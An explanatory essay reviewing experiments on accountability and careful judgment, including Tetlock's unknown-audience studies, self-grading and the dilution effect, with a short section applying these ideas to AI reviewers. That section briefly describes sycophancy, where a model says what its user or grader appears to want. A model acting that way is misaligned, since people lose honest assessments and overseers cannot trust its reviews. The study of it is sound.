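# Accountability to an unknown audience and careful judgment

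## What the experiments mean by accountability and by careful thinking

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one will have to explain and justify a judgment to someone else. Since the early 1980s, they have run experiments to test whether this expectation makes people judge more carefully, and whether it matters if people know their audience's views. Both questions are relevant to anyone who reviews work for a living, such as an auditor, an inspector or a journal referee, and now also to people who use language models to check code, essays or the answers of other models.

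The audience is the person or body to whom the judge must justify the judgment. An audience is unknown if the judge knows that it exists but does not know its views on the matter. The judge may still know much else about it, for example that the audience is a fellow student or an expert on the subject.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguished three ways of coping with an audience. People who know the audience's views and have not yet committed themselves tend to conform, moving their stated judgment towards the view they expect to meet. If they do not know its views, they cannot easily do this and may turn to preemptive self-criticism, looking for a critic's possible objections before settling on a view. People who have already taken a position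 tend towards defensive bolstering, in which they collect reasons for what they have already said. People can combine these strategies. For example, someone facing a stranger might guess at the stranger's opinion, move towards it, and also think harder.

### What accountability is not

People who expect to defend a judgment in person also expect others to see them, hear them and form an opinion of them, and this alone may explain the effect of accountability. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues tried to separate this expectation from the need to justify a judgment. They had 150 students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn and then grade their own work on an 11-point scale. One group expected to defend their grades, under their own names, to a doctoral student in logic and English composition. Another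 expected to justify their grades to the same person in writing, but anonymously. The rest did not have to justify their grades.

The named group gave themselves 7.21 on average, the anonymous group 7.94 and the unaccountable group 8.27. The last two figures do not differ reliably. So in this experiment, having to justify their grades did little to curb people's self-flattery unless they were also named.

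That result counts against the view that having to justify one's grades causes the effect, but the experiment did not cleanly separate justification from being named. Of the 49 people in the anonymous group who answered a check question, 21 said they did not need to justify their grades, against 5 of 45 in the named group. The difference in grades remained after Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. The experiment also measured how generously people graded their own essays, which is a different failing from weighing evidence badly and may not have the same remedy.

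Experimenters often use a tape recorder, which raises a similar worry because recording people is a standard way to make them self-conscious. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the similarity but said they had found the recorder necessary to convince participants that the discussion would take place. They argued that self-consciousness alone could not explain why groups with different audiences thought differently, since every accountable group in their experiment expected to be recorded.

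Accountability is different from telling people that a task is important. Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that raising the importance of a judgment makes overconfidence worse, whereas accountability reduces it. They also distinguish justifying a view from merely passing it on. People become more prone to explain behaviour by character and neglect circumstances when they expect to describe someone to a listener who knows nothing about the case, and less prone to do so when they expect to justify their view.

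Pay is harder to separate from accountability, partly because researchers disagree about whether it belongs in the definition. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, hold that the person making the judgment must expect a possible evaluation, believe that an explanation might be required, and believe that some reward or sanction depends on the result. On a strict reading, many laboratory studies would not meet the last condition, because the audience is a stranger with no power over the participant. They do meet it if looking foolish counts as a sanction, which seems reasonable.

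Two Virginia Tech theses address this point directly. In *The social context of accountability*, one group of raters expected feedback on how they justified their performance ratings, and another expected a reward. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* raises the possibility that reward explains part of the effect of Tetlock's usual procedure. The human evidence therefore does not fully separate the effect of having to explain a judgment from the effect of having something depend on how it is received.

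Here any expectation of having to justify oneself counts as accountability. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for the American intelligence agencies, contrasts process accountability, having to justify how one decided, with outcome accountability, being judged on how the decision turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015) adds that most real systems are hybrids of the two.

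### The usual manipulation

The standard experiment compares people who are promised anonymity with people who expect to discuss their opinions with someone. Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 students for their thoughts on four policy questions, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They told the unaccountable group that nobody could trace the answers, that researchers at another institution would analyse them, and that participants should write a five-digit number of their choice instead of a name. The accountable groups signed their names and learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some heard that this partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative, and others heard nothing about the partner's views.

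Other studies keep the contrast but change the audience. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had students predict a stranger's grades or estimate the likelihood that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Accountable participants expected the researchers to interview them about how they had used the information, and signed a form allowing the interview to be recorded. Only the expectation of an interview matters, since, as Hall and colleagues put it, the evaluation need not occur but must be possible.

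People in the comparison group are emphatically promised that no one will ever connect their judgments with them. Few people outside a laboratory make judgments under such a promise, so the group is an imperfect baseline. Some of the measured difference may come from secrecy making people lazier than usual. An ordinary reviewer, who half expects an occasional question, probably falls somewhere between the two groups.

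### Why the timing matters

Accountability is pre-decisional when judges learn of it before they see the evidence or take a position. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) reports the plainest test of whether this matters. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Some participants learned before reading the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned it afterwards, and some expected anonymity throughout. Those who learned it beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had confidence that better matched their accuracy than either of the other groups.

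One natural explanation is that a late warning cannot change how a person has already read the evidence. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 essay, reports the same pattern in a mock murder trial, where accountability made people less bound by their existing theories only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence.

Being committed to a position is different from having seen the evidence, though the two are easily confused. In the experiment on policy questions, all the accountable students knew about the discussion from the start, but some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale that the partner would see, and others did so afterwards. Once someone has marked the scale, changing position looks weak, so they turn to defending it. Tetlock and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers with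 little job security and a sceptical board put the most money into a failing policy. A reviewer who hears about the audience only after giving a verdict has the same reason to defend it.

### How experimenters score careful thinking

The measure that turns up most often is integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of a question a text recognises and how far it connects them. Trained coders assign it. They look first for differentiation, the number of distinct considerations, and then for integration, the links between them. Tetlock and colleagues give sample answers on capital punishment:

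- **Score 1:** the writer calls executions barbaric, says a civilised society does not kill to avenge a crime however evil, and cannot see why anyone struggles with this.
- **Score 3:** the writer is torn. Some crimes seem to demand death, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. The two thoughts stand side by side and nothing joins them.
- **Score 5:** the writer explains the disagreement by the different standpoints of victims and criminals, allows that leniency is sometimes right, and ends by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt.

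No answer in that study earned a 7, and the group averages were all between about 1.3 and 2.1. When an experimenter reports that accountability made people's thinking more complex, they have usually gone from seeing one side to half-acknowledging a second. The coding was fairly dependable, with a correlation of .87 between two coders' scores. Where the coders disagreed, the researchers used the score of the one who did not know the hypotheses.

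The score describes a text produced in a particular situation. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians (2010)*, a review of three decades of such research, treats it as a state rather than a lasting trait of the writer. The score also depends on wording. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock explained that presidential rhetoric scores higher when it is full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". Those words often mark real second thoughts, but they are also easy to add without any, which matters when the writer is a language model.

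Other measures test more directly how people handle evidence. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a recent experiment modelled on the murder trial, uses several of them. Participants read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt organisation, nine suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it and nine suggesting the opposite. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons from memory. The researchers counted how many items each person recalled correctly and how many errors they made, including arguments that had never appeared in the materials. They also timed the task as a rough measure of effort.

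The researchers varied the order of the items so they could look for order effects. If people who read the incriminating items last judge the executive more harshly, the last thing they read has carried too much weight (a recency effect). A primacy effect is the reverse, in which first impressions dominate. These are measures of good process, which researchers use when nobody can say what the right verdict was.

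Where a right answer exists, researchers can also measure accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is how close the judgments come to the right answer. Tetlock and Kim could measure it because they had the test-takers' real answers. Calibration compares confidence with success. A well-calibrated person who claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time.

Complexity and accuracy rose together in the personality task, but Tetlock and Boettger found a task in which complexity rose and accuracy fell. They studied the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant information to the evidence weakens a sound prediction. For example, weekly hours of study help predict a student's grades, while playing tennis a few times a month is irrelevant. When participants received both kinds of information, those who were accountable wrote more complex impressions than those who were not, but the irrelevant details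 also made their predictions less accurate. A high complexity score may therefore accompany a better or a worse judgment, depending on whether the extra considerations deserved any weight.

### Hits, false alarms and discernment

A reviewer's task has a simpler structure than most of these experiments. The reviewer sees some flawed work and some sound work, and either objects to each piece or doesn't. The hit rate H is the share of flawed pieces the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound pieces the reviewer objects to.

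Discernment is the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, as distinct from a readiness to object. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory and is called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% about −0.84. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flawed pieces and objects to 20% of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.68. If that reviewer, warned of a demanding audience, then catches 93% of the flawed pieces but also objects to 42% of the sound ones, d′ is still 1.68. The reviewer objects more readily but is no better at telling flawed work from sound work. A reviewer who objects equally often to flawed and sound work has a d′ of zero, no matter how many flaws they catch.

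The self-grading experiments show why both rates are needed. Accountable students gave their essays lower grades, but Sedikides and colleagues compared those grades with other students' self-grades, not with an independent mark. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the lower grades were more accurate.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges work produced by a person or by another model. The two main ways to change its behavior are prompting and reinforcement learning. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It can announce an audience, much as the experimenter's instructions did, and it doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers set by training). In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader (a person, another model or a program) scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers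 more likely.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user or grader appears to want, is the counterpart of conformity. A grader with consistent preferences may also in effect become a known audience, even if no prompt describes it, because training rewards the answers it prefers.

### Four views of the human evidence

Psychologists have read the human experiments in at least four ways, and more than one of them could be right:

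- An audience of unknown views makes people criticise their own reasoning.
- Accountability makes people work harder without making them better at telling good evidence from bad.
- People who expect questions look for the answer that is easiest to defend.
- What people have to justify matters more than who is listening.

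## The view that an audience of unknown views makes people criticise their own reasoning

Philip Tetlock's version of this view starts by comparing ordinary people with politicians. In a 1985 essay, he argued that psychologists had studied judgment as if people made up their minds alone, whereas outside the laboratory almost everyone has to answer to somebody. According to Psych Safety's summary, the essay's two main assumptions are that every society has to hold people to account for what they do, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of whoever they answer to. Tetlock meant this to supplement the older research, and he kept its picture of people as "cognitive misers" who like to reach a confident opinion quickly and with little work.

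Together these assumptions give the social contingency model, a theory of how people keep an audience's approval with the least effort. Suppose a council officer has to recommend for or against a new bypass and then defend the recommendation to a committee. If she knows that the committee wants the road, she can recommend it without weighing the arguments. Tetlock calls this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know what the committee wants, she can't use the shortcut, because any recommendation might meet objections. Her best protection is to think of the objections herself beforehand, which is called preemptive self-criticism. If she has already told the local paper that the road is a good idea, she puts her effort into finding reasons why she was right.

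On this account, careful thinking is a by-product of trying to please the committee. The officer considers the other side because the easier ways of pleasing the committee are unavailable, not because she has come to care more about the truth. Presumably she will stop once somebody tells her what the committee thinks.

The model can explain findings that otherwise look contradictory. Tetlock and colleagues mention that negotiators find it harder to reach a compromise if they expect to justify the deal to the people they represent, yet in other experiments accountability made people less biased. According to the model, the negotiators are tough because they know their own side wants them to be, whereas the people in the bias experiments didn't know what their audience wanted.

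In the 1985 essay, Tetlock also suggested a practical use. The political scientist Alexander George had recommended "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation debate a decision in a structured, balanced way. George thought it crucial that the leaders keep their own views to themselves, and Tetlock thought the idea particularly worth investigating.

### The first experiment

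Tetlock published a test of this idea in 1983. Some participants expected to justify their opinions to a person with known liberal or conservative views, and others to a person whose views they did not know. According to Psych Safety's summary, participants who knew the audience's views shifted their stated positions towards them and thought no more complexly than before. Those who did not know the audience's views kept their positions, thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate a critic's counterarguments.

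Tetlock and colleagues mention in passing that, among people in this early work who knew the audience's views, those who resisted shifting towards them thought more complexly than those who shifted. This is what one would expect if people criticise their own reasoning to prepare for an argument, since someone who has already agreed with the audience has no argument to prepare for. But it may also mean that people criticise their own reasoning because they expect disagreement, and that not knowing the audience's views is only one way of producing that expectation.

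### The 1989 experiment

Six years later Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three of the model's situations in their experiment on policy questions. They used eight groups of about 40 students, one for each combination of audience (none, unknown, liberal or conservative) and order (writing down thoughts before or after rating the policies). Students gave their views on capital punishment, the nuclear freeze, affirmative action quotas and tuition fees at the University of California. The liberal partner supposedly supported quotas and the freeze and opposed tuition fees and capital punishment, while the conservative partner supposedly took the opposite position on each.

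Students rated every policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good), which the researchers combined into one attitude score. Accountable students knew that the partner would see these ratings, but the researchers promised everyone that their written thoughts would stay confidential. This promise strengthens the evidence for the model because it makes it less likely that students wrote complex thoughts merely to impress the partner.

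In the averages below, both scores run from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude score is more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

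Among the students who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a partner of unknown views wrote more complex thoughts than each of the other three groups, and these differences were statistically reliable. The difference from the anonymous group was reliable on three of the four issues and went in the same direction on the fourth, tuition. Students who knew their partner's politics shifted towards their partner's views, by 0.69 for a liberal partner and 0.43 for a conservative one.

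The average for students who knew nothing of their partner's views fell only slightly, from 4.80 to 4.68. Tetlock and colleagues had worried that people facing a stranger might lazily move to the middle of the scale to avoid sharp disagreement. The average gives little sign of this but can't rule it out, since liberals moving down to the middle and conservatives moving up to it would partly cancel out.

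Expecting to explain themselves to a stranger made students' thoughts less complex if they had already committed themselves by rating the policies, but more complex if they had not. Among those who rated the policies first, students who expected a partner of unknown views scored 0.25 below the anonymous group on complexity, those who expected a liberal scored 0.32 below, and those who expected a conservative scored 0.17 below.

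This reversal is probably the best evidence for the model. If accountability only made people more alert, more anxious or keener to do well, it should push their thinking in the same direction whatever the order of the tasks. Accountable students were more nervous than anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more uncomfortable, but they also said they had more fun. These differences did not depend on when they wrote their thoughts or who they expected to meet. Only the model's distinction between having and not having a position to defend explains the change in direction.

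Commitment by itself did not simplify students' thinking. Anonymous students scored 1.56 if they wrote first and 1.64 if they rated first, which is no real difference. Tetlock and colleagues had expected some simplification here too, on the theory that people like to feel consistent even in private. Apparently, commitment simplified thinking only when students also had to defend their views to someone.

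Anonymous students listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already rated the policies and 1.75 if they had not, while the number of conservative thoughts barely changed. Since most of the students were liberal, this looks like people adding reasons for their own side. Some bolstering may therefore happen in private as well, even if it does not show up in the complexity score.

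### How big is the effect?

Students facing an unknown audience scored 0.49 higher on average than anonymous students, about 8% of the complexity scale's range. The best group averaged 2.05, well short of 3, the score for explicitly recognising two sides. Some students must have scored above that average, as an average near 2 could come from a mixture of 1s and 3s, but much of the thinking was one-sided even in the most favourable condition.

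Anonymous students who wrote first listed 1.75 liberal and 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Students who expected a partner of unknown views listed 1.64 and 0.89. Both pairs add up to 2.53, so on average, expecting this partner led students to swap a liberal thought for a conservative one on roughly one issue in nine, without listing more thoughts overall.

The effect is large, however, compared with the differences between students. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 0.87 standard deviations between the anonymous group and the unknown-audience group. If the scores followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen student from the unknown-audience group would outscore a randomly chosen anonymous student about 73% of the time. This figure is rough, because scores so near the bottom of the scale can't follow a normal curve very closely. The two measures of the effect are consistent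 because students varied little in how complexly they wrote, so even a small change in score is large by comparison.

Reviewers are seldom anonymous, so for anyone who wants to improve a review process, the more useful comparison is between reviewers who know the opinion of the person they answer to and reviewers who don't. In this experiment, people who didn't know their audience's views scored 0.39 points higher than those with a liberal audience and 0.29 points higher than those with a conservative one, a difference of about a third of a point.

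The order of the tasks mattered more than any of this. With an unknown audience, students who wrote before committing themselves scored 0.66 higher than students who wrote afterwards. If the result carries over to other settings, stopping reviewers from announcing a verdict early would do more good than hiding the views of the person they report to.

None of these figures is about getting the right answer, since there isn't an agreed one on capital punishment or the nuclear freeze.

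### What did not fit

Students moved towards a known audience's views only when they wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies. Among those students, the ratings of those expecting a liberal and those expecting a conservative differed by 1.12 points. Among students who rated the policies straight away, the two groups gave nearly identical ratings (4.71 and 4.67). This fits poorly with Tetlock's term "acceptability heuristic", which implies that conforming is quick and almost automatic, and so should have appeared in the immediate ratings too.

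Students seem to have conformed by imagining how a liberal or conservative partner would see the issue, finding more arguments on that side, and then rating the policy with those arguments in mind. This account is supported by the fact that the shifts became smaller when Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each student had listed. The shifts did not disappear, however, so some of the change in ratings happened without any change in the thoughts that students reported.

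In this experiment, the students who had time to reflect were the ones who conformed. This fits poorly with the premise that people conform to save effort. It also suggests that giving people more time to reflect would not help them resist what they know their audience wants.

In an interview decades later, Tetlock allowed for several kinds of shift in people's views (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*). Sometimes people drift unconsciously towards what they take to be the prevailing view, and sometimes they move on purpose. He also described "elastic-band shifts", where people move to the audience's position and return to their own when the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment could not detect these because the researchers took the ratings only once, while students still expected the discussion.

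The results for the conservative audience pose a different problem for this view. Besides complexity, the researchers measured the share of a student's thoughts on an issue that fell on the side with more of them, so a score of 1 means completely one-sided. Among students who wrote first, those expecting a partner of unknown views scored 0.75 and those expecting a conservative scored 0.74, while the anonymous group and the group expecting a liberal both scored 0.82. By this measure, students expecting a conservative had thoughts just as mixed as those expecting a partner of unknown views.

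The likely reason is that most of these students were liberal. In total they listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. For most of them a conservative partner was an opponent, and preparing to meet an opponent means thinking of that person's arguments. They could do this by imagining any conservative, so the audience's views didn't need to be unknown.

This fits the suspicion that expected disagreement explains much of the effect, but two findings count against it being the whole explanation. First, students who expected a conservative wrote less complex thoughts than students who didn't know their audience's views (1.76 against 2.05), even though the mixture of thoughts was the same. Perhaps those expecting a conservative listed the opposing points without taking them as seriously. Second, among students who expected a conservative, the thoughts of those who took liberal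 positions were no more complex than the thoughts of those who took conservative ones. Expected disagreement did go with complexity among students who expected a liberal, where the more conservative students wrote more complex thoughts.

Tetlock and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the liberal mood on campus rather than to any difference between liberal and conservative minds. Someone who disagrees with the partner but has everyone else's support may feel little need for self-criticism. The explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, and testing it would require repeating the experiment on a conservative campus.

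Personality explained less than the researchers had hoped. They expected dogmatic students to bolster more and criticise themselves less. Dogmatic students wrote somewhat simpler thoughts in general, but they responded to accountability no differently from other students. Socially anxious students wrote more complex thoughts than others when they expected a partner of unknown views, and simpler ones when they had already rated the policies and expected a conservative partner. This is consistent with the idea that worry about how one will come across drives both self-criticism and bolstering. However, these results come from groups of about 40 students each, and the researchers tested many such correlations, most of which showed no clear relationship.

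### First impressions, character and confidence

If self-criticism is useful, it should reduce mistakes as well as make people's thoughts more complex. Tetlock ran three experiments on well-known biases to test whether it reduces mistakes.

The earliest study, also from 1983, was the mock murder trial. Tetlock found a primacy effect, in which the first evidence counts most, and accountability reduced it. Tetlock and colleagues explain that accountable people were more willing to attend to all the evidence and to revise an early impression when something contradicted it. Mock trials do not always show a primacy effect, and in some of them the last evidence counts most.

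The timing result mentioned earlier makes it less likely that accountable people merely gave cautious verdicts near the middle of the scale, which would also have made the order of the evidence matter less. People who learned they were accountable only after reading the evidence had just as much reason to be cautious, but accountability did not reduce the effect of order on their verdicts.

In the 1985 experiment, people read an essay and judged what its writer really believed. Readers in such experiments tend to assume that the writer holds the opinion in the essay, even when they know the writer was told which side to take. Psychologists call this mistake over-attribution. Accountable readers made it less often, which Tetlock and colleagues credit to the readers' greater sensitivity to the pressures on the writer.

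In the third experiment, Tetlock and Kim's personality task, warning people early that they would be held accountable improved both the accuracy and the calibration of their predictions. This experiment is the most persuasive of the three because the predictions could be scored as right or wrong.

Other researchers have had similar results. In a survey of the field, the National Academies cite studies in which accountability improved people's calibration, made them pay more attention to evidence against their own hypothesis, and helped them judge how closely two things vary together. But the evidence is mixed, and the National Academies call the research as a whole a confusing "patchwork quilt". Tetlock and Boettger themselves showed, in their experiment on irrelevant information, that accountability can make a bias worse.

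The case for the model also has a gap. Tetlock's three bias experiments varied whether people were accountable and when they found out, but not whether they knew the audience's views. The experiments of 1983 and 1989 that did vary this measured opinions and complexity, where there was no mistake to correct. So there is evidence that accountability announced in advance reduces some biases, and evidence that an unknown audience makes people's thoughts more complex. The claim that an unknown audience reduces bias *better than a known one* has to be inferred from the two together. The inference seems reasonable, since a person who has simply adopted the audience's opinion has little reason to go back over the evidence, but it is still a guess. It would be easy to test by running the murder case again with an audience that people believed to be tough on crime.

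### Grading one's own essay

Sedikides and colleagues asked whether accountability also makes people more critical of their own work. Besides the experiment that separated named from anonymous students, they ran three others with the same basic task. Students graded their own essays, and the accountable ones expected to defend their grades to a person called Chris Becker. They did not know whether Becker would like the essay, so the audience's views were unknown in the sense relevant to the model.

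In the first experiment, with 77 students, the accountable group graded themselves lower than the unaccountable group, at 6.31 against 6.82 on a nine-point scale. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such slight pressure from a stranger with no power over the students might have had no effect, or it might have made them boast, as people often do when they feel threatened.

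The second experiment, with 82 students, varied Becker's qualifications. Half the students heard that Becker was a prize-winning doctoral student, and half that Becker was still at high school. On an 11-point scale, accountable students gave themselves an average grade of 7.71 (just under a B) and unaccountable students 9.43 (between a B+ and an A−). Students also graded themselves lower if Becker was the expert. But accountability lowered grades by about the same amount whichever description students heard, so respect for an expert can't fully explain the effect.

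In the last experiment, some of the 115 students heard that Becker was very judgmental and would pick over every sentence, while others heard that Becker was relaxed and would form no impression of them. Accountable students who expected the judgmental Becker gave themselves an average grade of 6.37. Those who expected the relaxed one gave themselves 7.78, almost the same as the 7.79 average for all unaccountable students. So expecting to explain their grades made students stricter only if they also thought the listener would judge them.

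The researchers concluded that accountability works here partly by turning people's attention to their own weaknesses. Students who expected the judgmental Becker reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers, which sounds a lot like preemptive self-criticism. But the judgmental Becker seems to have had this effect on unaccountable students too, and they still graded themselves generously, at 8.08, so thinking about one's faults was evidently not enough to lower the grade. The manipulation was also weaker than intended. When asked directly, students who had heard about the judgmental Becker did not reliably expect more evaluation than the others did.

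A second reading fits the model less well. A student who hears that the reader is harsh doesn't know the reader's opinion of the essay, but can make a good guess that it will be low. The student may then give themselves a low grade to agree with the reader in advance or to avoid looking conceited. That would be conformity to an audience whose views are only nominally unknown. The experiments don't show whether students were conforming or really criticising their own work, because both would lower the grades and there was no independent mark to compare them with.

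### When accountability should help

By the end of the 1990s there were enough studies to ask when accountability improves judgment and when it doesn't. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed them and arrived at a demanding set of conditions. People are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

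- has views they do not know
- is interested in accuracy
- is interested in how they reached the judgment, more than in which judgment they reached
- knows the subject reasonably well
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

Most of these conditions follow from the model. People have less reason to check their arguments for flaws beforehand if the listener knows too little about the subject to notice them. If the listener cares only about the conclusion, people have a reason to guess which one will please. Legitimacy is a little different because it concerns whether people accept the demand to justify themselves at all. Beck quotes the review's warning that people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their own views even more strongly or stop making an effort.

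The evidence above supports some of the conditions much better than others. Three experiments show that people need to know early that they will be accountable, and two show that it makes a difference when the audience's views are unknown. The evidence on the audience's knowledge is mixed. The students in the 1989 experiment expected to talk to another student, who had no special expertise or known devotion to accuracy, but their thoughts still became more complex. In the essay experiment, accountability worked even if the reader was a high-school pupil. An informed audience may well increase the effect, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

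The list also contains a tension, because people who know that their audience values accuracy and sound reasoning know something important about its views. They can please it by thinking carefully. On this reading, the acceptability heuristic and preemptive self-criticism are much the same, and it is hard to tell whether people reason better because they don't know the audience's opinion or because they know its standards. The 1989 experiment is some evidence that not knowing the opinion matters by itself, because participants who didn't know their partner's views didn't know the partner's standards either.

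Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, were similarly cautious. They rejected simple answers about when accountability improves judgment and proposed a framework of many factors for predicting whether it will reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tetlock told Beck more bluntly that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. He added that people need to respect the audience.

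Keeping an audience's views unknown is particularly hard outside a laboratory. The students in these experiments had no way to find out what their partner thought. Politicians do, and Tetlock pointed out to Beck that they spend a lot of time with pollsters whose job is to tell them what their audience thinks. According to the model, everyone has a similar motive to find out, since people who know the audience's views can go back to the easier strategy of agreeing with them. An employee can ask a colleague what the boss thought of the last report, or remember which reports the boss sent back.

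## The view that accountability adds effort but not discernment

People who expect to justify a judgment may try harder without getting better at telling which information is relevant. On this view, they use more of the information in front of them, which improves their judgment if the information is relevant and damages it if it is not.

The main evidence comes from Tetlock's own work. In the experiment on irrelevant information, Tetlock and Boettger looked for a task where accountability would do harm. The earlier experiments on bias had all used tasks where considering more information helps, but doing so could backfire when only one or two facts matter.

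### The student and the patient

The 160 students in the experiment each made two predictions. One was the grade average of a student called Robert, and the other was the likelihood that a psychotherapy patient called David was a child abuser. Everyone received some evidence that pointed clearly one way. For Robert, this was his weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31. For David, it was either violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or a wish to adopt a second child and voluntary work at a local school. Students then received one of the following:

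- nothing further
- irrelevant facts, such as that Robert is cheerful, or that David once hurt his back skiing
- supporting facts, such as that the hard-working Robert enjoys intellectual activities
- opposing facts, such as that the hard-working Robert finds most of his courses boring.

Tetlock and Boettger had 45 other students rate about 50 facts for each task. They used a fact as irrelevant evidence only if at least 80% of the raters thought it had no value for the prediction. Participants could also ignore the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger told anyone who found nothing useful to predict the university's average of about 3.0 for Robert, or the midpoint of an 11-point scale for David.

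The accountable students learned about their interview before they saw any evidence, and they didn't know what the researchers thought of Robert or David. The experiment therefore met the two best-supported conditions for accountability to help.

Predictions for the hard-working Robert and the lazy one were almost mirror images, so Tetlock and Boettger combined them by measuring how far each prediction was from 3.0. They did the same for David, measuring from the midpoint. The averages were:

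| Evidence | Robert, unaccountable | Robert, accountable | David, unaccountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound evidence only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With opposing facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts cut the distance from 0.58 to 0.32 among unaccountable students, who kept about 55% of a sound prediction. They cut it from 0.62 to 0.11 among accountable students, who kept about 18%. The accountable students' prediction for a Robert who studied 31 hours a week fell from about 3.6 to about 3.1, close to what they would have predicted knowing nothing about him. For David, unaccountable students kept about 62% and accountable students again kept about 18%.

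The two tasks gave very similar results, but the same students did both, and each average in the table comes from only 20 of them. The extra dilution among accountable students was statistically significant in both tasks, though not by a wide margin.

### Why an irrelevant fact should change nothing

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

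new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the fact if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone knows that Robert studies 31 hours a week and puts the odds that his grades are above average at 4 to 1, or 80%. They then learn that he plays tennis a few times a month. If 30% of hard-working students with above-average grades play that much tennis, and so do 30% of hard-working students with lower grades, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and ten more facts of this kind would not change them.

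An opposing fact lowers the odds. If boredom with one's courses is four times as common among hard-working students with lower grades as among those with higher grades, its likelihood ratio is 1/4, and the odds fall to 1 to 1. Accountable students given irrelevant facts about Robert responded almost as strongly as those given opposing facts.

This argument has a small gap, because the raters judged the irrelevant facts without knowing Robert's study hours, and a fact that is uninformative in general can be informative about someone who studies 31 hours a week. But it is hard to see how facts about tennis or cheerfulness could be informative enough to justify giving up four-fifths of a prediction.

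One explanation is that people average evidence when they should multiply it. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes dilution this way, since weak evidence can lower an average even if it points in the right direction. As a simple model, give Robert's study hours a weight of 1 and the irrelevant facts a combined weight of w, and suppose that people treat the irrelevant facts as evidence of an average student. The share of the prediction that remains is then 1 / (1 + w). A share of 55% implies a w of about 0.8, and a share of 18% implies about 4.6. On this model, accountable students gave the irrelevant facts more than four times the weight they gave Robert's study hours.

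The students' written impressions suggest how trivial facts came to matter so much. One student read that Robert had never dated anyone for longer than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability, and expected his grades to suffer. Another decided a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought someone who played sport must have plenty of energy and so would do well. Tetlock and Boettger called this "interpretive overkill", and found it most often in the most complex impressions.

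This fits poorly with the idea that accountable people criticise their own reasoning. A student preparing for a critic might have asked whether cheerful people actually get worse grades. These students seem instead to have prepared to explain why they had left something out.

### Were they only being cautious?

Tetlock and Boettger had anticipated a simpler explanation, that accountable people might make predictions near the middle of the scale because extreme ones are hard to justify. If so, accountable students should have made more moderate predictions than other students, whatever evidence they had.

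When students had only sound evidence, the accountable ones made predictions that were, if anything, slightly more extreme than those of unaccountable students. Adding supporting facts made accountable students' predictions more extreme, and again more extreme than those of unaccountable students. The difference between the groups was largest for David, where accountable students' predictions averaged 3.65 points from the midpoint and unaccountable students' averaged 2.65. Accountable students made these bolder predictions even though they were less confident overall. General caution can't explain both this result and their moderation when they had irrelevant facts.

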